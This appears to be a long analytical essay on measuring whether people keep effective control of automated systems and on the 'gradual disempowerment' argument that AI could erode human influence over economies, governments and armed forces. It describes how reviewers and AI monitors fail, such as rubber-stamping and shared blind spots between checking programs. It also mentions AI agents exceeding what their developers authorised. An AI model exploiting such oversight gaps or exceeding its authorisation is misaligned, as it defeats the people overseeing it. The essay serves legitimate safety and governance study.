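The study is small, and George and colleagues present it mainly to demonstrate a method. Drivers knew the automation might fail and faced eight failures in about 14 minutes, so the study did not test boredom. The researchers also acknowledge that feeling in control does not prove that a person is in control. On this evidence, questionnaires can help designers find annoying or confusing controls, but regulators should not accept them as proof of effective oversight.

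### Override rates

Measuring effective control requires examining what operators do and whether it works. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who supervise AI programming agents, distinguishes perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. It measures perceived oversight by asking participants to rate their own thoroughness, behavioural oversight by observing whether they look for evidence beyond the agent's first output, and effective oversight by testing whether they find a defect hidden in the code.

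The override rate, the share of recommendations that a person rejects or changes, is the easiest measure to collect because most systems already log it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That inference requires enough decisions. If the machine errs once in a thousand, even a careful reviewer will probably have nothing to override in ten.

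An override rate above zero is harder to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not always mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well. In a log, the students who overrode the strong system too often would have appeared to be exercising good independent judgment.

A falling rate is just as ambiguous. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 cases and assumes that every override is correct.

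| | At first | Machine improves | Reviewer checks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Override rate | 4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 2 | 42 |

The log looks identical in the last two columns, although the number of errors that get through falls in one and quadruples in the other. The human share in Douer and Meyer's model would not distinguish the two cases either. It falls from 0.24 to 0.07 in both if the recommendations and overrides are evenly split between acting and not acting.

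To tell the two apart, someone has to measure the machine's error rate by independently checking a sample of cases, including ones where the reviewer agreed with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing such agreements and requiring a written reason for both agreeing and disagreeing. If only disagreement takes extra work, a busy reviewer will tend to agree.

The audits may have to be large. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for anyone who claims that a machine's work needs no review. They should divide three by the error rate they would accept, and check that many cases without finding a mistake. An organisation that can tolerate one error in a thousand would need to check about 3,000 cases without finding one, and to repeat the audit with new cases whenever the supplier changed the model.

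### Decision times

Decision time can show that a proper check was impossible. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds cannot have read a long intelligence file, even if he says he was careful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the median review time with the time available and counting the cases waiting for review. If a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the paper recommends letting the machine act within preset limits rather than asking a person for meaningless approvals.

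Long review times are much weaker evidence than short ones, because a reviewer may open a file and answer the phone, or spend ten minutes rereading the machine's own summary. An expert may also need less time than a beginner to check a file equally well. A short median time can result from a sensible decision to save time on easy files for the hard ones. If managers set a minimum time, staff will probably learn to leave files open until it has passed.

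Records of what people looked at are more informative. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which reviewers received draft briefs with an error rate of 30 per cent. When they were told the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one check against the source material. When they were told it was 3 per cent, 29 of the 40 reviews included none, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none in the other group. The experiment did not examine how people search when errors are rare, so its results may not apply to a control room. But it suggests that exaggerated claims about a machine's accuracy can weaken review even when staff have enough time.

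### Planted errors

A supervisor can directly measure whether reviewers catch mistakes by mixing cases with known errors into the normal workload and counting how many they find. Unlike the override rate, this measure can be interpreted without knowing how often the machine is wrong.

Small declines in performance are hard to detect in small samples. A reviewer who handles 200 files a day could receive two planted errors a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days. If she normally catches 80 per cent, she will find 32 on average, but anything from 27 to 37 would be normal variation. A fall to 50 per cent would be obvious within a month, but a fall to 70 per cent might look like bad luck. The combined rate for ten such reviewers would usually lie between 76 and 84 per cent, so a fall to 70 per cent across the whole team would be detectable.

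*Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can overstate how well people detect real ones. This could be because supervisors plant mistakes that are easier to recognise, reviewers learn to spot the supervisor's style, or the extra errors keep reviewers more alert than usual. Real mistakes often fit the rest of the evidence, like the Royal Majesty's steady, plausible but wrong position. Past accidents and near misses, with the details changed, are therefore probably the best source of test cases.

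A false target planted in a live weapon's queue could kill someone if the reviewer approved it, so the software would have to block any attack on that target automatically, and the block would itself need testing. Using exercises or recorded data would be safer, but reviewers would know that nothing real was at stake.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends also testing reviewers without the machine's help. It proposes that they record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, so that an auditor can see how often it changed their minds. This takes longer, but reviewers could do it for a random sample of cases, as long as they did not know in advance which ones an auditor would examine.

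### Fallback drills

Drills test whether staff can keep the system safe when the automation is switched off or made to fail without an alert. Of these indicators, only drills test manual fallback directly. Staff who catch a wrong recommendation may still be unable to manage if the machine fails altogether.

A good drill measures several intervals separately, starting with how long the failure goes unnoticed. Failures went unnoticed for almost an hour and a half before the 2003 blackout and for more than 33 hours on the Royal Majesty. A drill that begins with the announcement "the automation has failed" skips this stage, which was decisive in both accidents.

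The next measurements are how long staff take to find the cause and to bring the system to a safe state. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends timing this in exercises to see whether people can stop a system before the harm becomes irreversible. Organisers should also record the harm caused by stopping it, such as the number of customers who lose power or the hours a base goes undefended, because override rates, decision times and planted errors don't measure that.

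Drills give misleading results when managers make them too easy, for example by scheduling them on quiet days, choosing their best crew or repeating a scenario that everyone has practised. A crew that revises the manual the night before will do better than one that meets the same failure at four in the morning. Surprise drills with a randomly chosen shift are more accurate, though on an operating power grid or ship most would have to be run in a simulator. No drill can cover every failure, but Facebook's recovery in 2021 suggests that practice builds general skill even when people haven't rehearsed the exact failure they face.

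### Detecting erosion

To detect a gradual loss of control, an organisation has to keep its test the same over time. Planted errors and surprise drills can stay at the same difficulty for years, so a decline in the results is much more likely to come from the people or their working conditions. Override rates and decision times also change with the machine's accuracy and the number of cases, so they are best used as daily warnings that something needs a closer look.

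The two tests can also produce different results. A team might keep catching most planted errors with the machine's help while taking longer each year to run the system without it. This is likely if supervision maintains some skills and lets others decay. An organisation that measured only the team's combined performance with the machine would miss the decline, and might even record an improvement as the software got better.

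Averages can also hide a loss of skill between generations of staff. Suppose half the staff worked by hand before the automation arrived and pass 90 per cent of manual drills, while newer colleagues pass 50 per cent. The team's average is 70 per cent. If the older half retires and its replacements perform like the newer staff, the average falls to 50 per cent although no individual has got worse. Reporting the two groups' results separately would reveal the problem years earlier, while experienced staff were still there to teach the others.

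All of this requires a baseline, which is best recorded before a system takes over a task, while staff still do the work every day. An organisation that starts testing ten years later can measure further decline, but it will not know how much skill it has already lost.

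## Whether small handovers add up to a loss of control

Drills and planted errors can show whether one organisation is losing control of one system. They are less useful for judging whether thousands of handovers, each sensible at the time, could leave people with little influence over their economy, government and armed forces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, sets out in detail how this could happen without an AI that plots to seize power or any single disaster.

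Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a similar slow decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He feared that machines would become better at pursuing what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what people want, which is less crime. He also feared that people would gradually lose the ability to correct this. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why governments and companies might accept it.

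### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Even a government that ignores voters has to worry about strikes and unpaid taxes. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilisation serves human interests mostly because people are useful to institutions.

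States that live on oil revenue are a partial test, because they need little tax from their citizens. Many are autocratic, as the argument predicts. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. Institutions that formed while the state depended on its people can apparently outlast that dependence, at least for some decades.

The next premise is that AI removes the need for people's work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this formally, with an AI's gains from trading with humans falling to zero as its dependence on them ends. The theorem cannot show that this dependence will end. One of the paper's analogies is a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion, normally a cell's power source, after acquiring another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work. Economic growth might make people cheap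 to support even if nobody needs them, but the paper responds that people need land, food and energy, and that an AI able to outbid them for these would leave them with less.

Competition then rewards whoever delegates most. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI run everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 8 per cent. After 20 years the second company has 41 per cent of their combined business, and after 50 years it has 29 per cent. Human control can therefore become rarer without any manager deciding against it. But if human oversight prevents enough expensive mistakes, the second company grows faster instead. Whether competition rewards delegation therefore depends on what human control costs, which probably varies widely between industries.

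People may lose influence before AI works without them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams made up of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, economically important work could drift away from those values while people still do part of it.

Finally, when people lose influence over one institution, they become less able to correct the others. People who no longer earn wages depend more on the state for income, while the state depends less on their taxes. Regulators can also come to rely on the companies they regulate. The World Economic Forum article on oversight argues that the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from such companies, because few people outside them have it.

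Kulveit and colleagues show how decline could spread from one institution to another, but recovery could spread in the same way. For example, a government that still answers to voters can tax AI companies, pay for independent experts and require manual drills. Whether decline or recovery spreads probably depends on whether people act while several institutions still work well.

### A government that needs fewer soldiers

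The argument is most worrying when applied to the security forces. If a government antagonises its army and police too much, or does too much harm to the people they come from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But refusal is not a reliable check. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed.

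Autonomous weapons could weaken this check by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. Suppose a government could hold its capital city with either 20,000 soldiers or 200 technicians and a fleet of drones. It would be much easier to find 200 people who will obey any order than 20,000. Kulveit and colleagues add that better surveillance might let a state predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government.

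*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces and asks whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience, which may have helped to prevent nuclear war. Engineers could leave some room, for example by requiring officers from separate commands to release each group of weapons. This would be slow, but the delay matters little when a government is deciding whether to send forces into its own cities.

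*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states could lose control because AI acts on its own or because a growing number of citizens become redundant and disaffected. These states rely on loyalty and honour, which do not motivate machines. Factory workers and mechanics would still have to build, charge and repair drones, so they would hold some of the soldiers' power to refuse until machines did those jobs too.

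The argument applies more to some kinds of military automation than to others. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can't break up a demonstration, even if its crew has little control over it. Software that scores most of a population from surveillance data, as officers said Lavender did, fires no weapons but could be far more useful to a government that fears its own citizens.

### What makes a handover hard to undo

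Relying on machines does not by itself make people permanently powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether people can take authority back.

Rivals' speed makes this harder, and the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine already treats it as a possible reason for full autonomy. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders program "red lines" into their drone fleets, then find them difficult to remove and fear that removing them would look weak to voters. The scenario is hypothetical, but the political problem is real, because a president who restores a human veto will be blamed if the next attack succeeds.

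*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control, which would give rivals something to trade. But either side could cheat, because satellites, which can photograph a missile silo, can't show whether a drone's software waits for approval.

Organisations also get rid of the alternatives, as the United States did with Loran-C. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) attributes this kind of lock-in less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate. One of its examples is railway gauges. Once companies have built track and trains to one width, they can't change one without changing the other. An army that disbands its analysts and closes their training courses faces a similar problem, because rebuilding takes years and somebody has to pay for both systems in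 the meantime.

### Lost skill: the evidence from colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors become less skilled after using such tools. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

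Before the centres introduced AI, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unassisted procedures (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the rate may have been changing for other reasons.

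A later Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
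|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after the removal. Given the statistical uncertainty, however, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to roughly 23 per cent or risen to roughly 31 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a decline like the Polish one. The software also had not helped them find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it much.

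AI might even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors in Kraków who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

These results do not transfer easily to a control room or a ship. The doctors still examined patients themselves, and the software only flagged things for them to check. A grid operator may go months without taking over from the automation, so her skills could fade more than theirs did. But she can practise on a simulator, and an outage gives her clearer feedback than a missed adenoma gives a doctor. The Polish study strengthens the case for recording a baseline, but it does not give a rate of decline for other fields.

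### Ten systems and one supplier

Skilled staff may still be unable to recover several systems at once. Suppose automation fails on the same day in ten systems, including the power grid, the ports and the telephone network, and staff have a 95 per cent chance of recovering each one by hand. If the attempts are independent, the chance of recovering all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent.

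Suppose that staff in all ten places need the same supplier's login service to reach the manual controls. In 4 per cent of such emergencies the service is down and nobody can recover anything. Other problems are rare enough that each system still has a 95 per cent chance of recovery overall. The last column shows the extreme case in which only the shared service can fail.

| | Independent causes | Mostly a shared cause | Only a shared cause |
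|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovering any one system | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average number that stay down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all ten recover | 60% | 86% | 95% |
| Chance that five or more stay down | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 20 |

The shared service makes a complete recovery more likely, because failures no longer happen separately, but it also makes the loss of at least half the systems more than 600 times as likely. Losing many systems at once is much worse for a country than losing one at a time, because engineers from nine working systems can help with the tenth. If all ten are down, no engineers are free to help, and the people restarting the grid may not have working telephones.

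An auditor who tests each system separately will find the same 95 per cent in every column. To see the difference, the auditor would have to run a drill on several systems at once, with the supplier's services switched off. Using several suppliers helps only if they do not share a component or a flaw. In 2025, the three copies of Amazon's DNS software shared a flaw.

A common supplier has advantages too. It can repair ten systems with one update, and staff who know one system can work on another. Operators can have these advantages and still keep a separate way to reach the manual controls.

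### Whether obedient AI would leave its owners in charge

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, accepts that people may stop earning wages. But it argues that if AI does what its owners want, they receive the income from it, which governments can tax and redistribute. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would keep their power, because truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it and help them coordinate. The critique rates this extreme concentration of power as roughly ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned AI.

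This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It is much less reassuring about armed forces, because a president's control over an army does not help citizens who can no longer restrain it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* notes that the alignment problem then moves from the machines to the people who control them. Obedience is also far from certain, since in 2026 several AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised.

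Defenders of the gradual argument reply that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. An institution's AI might serve the institution rather than its head, who would be left approving its decisions. British ministers, for example, act in the name of a king who decides almost nothing. This example shows that a ruler can end up with only nominal control, but not that the change can go unnoticed, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

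The critique also makes the best case it can for the other side. With about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, hundreds of people would have to agree to slow down. Slightly misaligned AI might give its users an advantage, and people tend to adopt beliefs that justify what benefits them. Two countries' AIs could not easily verify each other's promises, because each would need to inspect the other's training data and code, and neither country would trust a foreign AI with that access. The critique describes this scenario as more convincing than expected, though still not very likely.

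Handing over decisions could also be the right choice. People are often selfish or incompetent, and the critique argues that well-aligned AI could increase their effective control of a situation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without controlling AI systems directly. An automatic brake does this for one narrow purpose. Doing it for a whole government is harder because people disagree about what they want and change their minds, so they need to be able to revise the instructions.

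### Handovers that people have reversed

According to the critique, gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a sudden takeover because people should have time to notice a gradual decline and respond. People have previously taken authority back from machines or restored a manual alternative.

After the shootdowns of 2003, the US Army gave Patriot crews a control that makes the system wait for their approval again. Amazon disabled its DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault behind its 2025 outage. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, about a decade after dropping the subject, partly because GPS is vulnerable to attack.

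In all these cases, one organisation had the authority to act, a recent accident or a specific threat gave it a reason, and people still knew the older method. None of the organisations had to give up a decisive advantage to a rival. The closest case was the Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot fire, which was never tested by a successful missile attack. The precedents are good evidence that people can reverse single handovers, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when many systems depend on each other or an enemy would benefit.

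Jedlička objects more broadly that scenarios like Kulveit's include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose work or status organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

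The forecast should account for opposition, as the objection says, but the machine-breakers failed to stop the machines. The screenwriters had more leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will remove this kind of leverage, so opposition is most likely to succeed early. Differences between countries help if a country that keeps more human control can show that this works, but they help less if faster rivals can outcompete or defeat that country.

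### Using AI to oversee AI

AI could also restore some of the time and information that people have lost to automation. A second program can check every recommendation from the first, which no human team could do, and send the doubtful ones to a person. Reviewers who have only twenty seconds for each case would then have fewer cases and more time for each.

How much a second program helps by checking the first depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose the first makes 100 errors and the second normally catches 90 per cent of them, which leaves ten. If both learned from the same faulty data, they might share a blind spot that covers half the errors. The second program would then miss those 50 and catch 45 of the rest, leaving 55. Planting errors can reveal shared blind spots, provided that people who built neither program choose the errors.

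People also have a cruder form of control that doesn't require understanding the AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that people keep leverage over AI by controlling the chips and data centres it needs. But if hospitals and power grids run on the same data centres, shutting those centres down may do more damage than leaving them on.

### How anyone could tell

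A theory of gradual decline is hard to test, because its supporters can always say that the decline has only begun. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against arguments for AI catastrophe in general. They also complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for opponents to answer. They are not neutral, since they were replying to critics who accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, but the charge deserves an answer.

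*Gradual Disempowerment* provides a text to criticise and proposes ways to measure human influence, though measuring it will still involve judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence). It notes that any score depends on which kinds of influence people value, and a low score describes one moment without showing that the loss is permanent. *Who's in Charge?* looks for disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, which is a useful first step. But somebody who lets a chatbot write a difficult email may regain her independence the next day, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* is about lasting changes in institutions.

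The theory's premises are easier to test one by one than the theory as a whole. For armed forces and infrastructure, researchers could track how many people a government needs in order to use force, whether staff can still run systems by hand, and how often organisations take authority back after a failure. The theory would be much less credible if delegation grew rapidly for ten years and none of these measures got worse. Its critics would have to explain why if manual skills declined and organisations rarely took authority back even after serious accidents.
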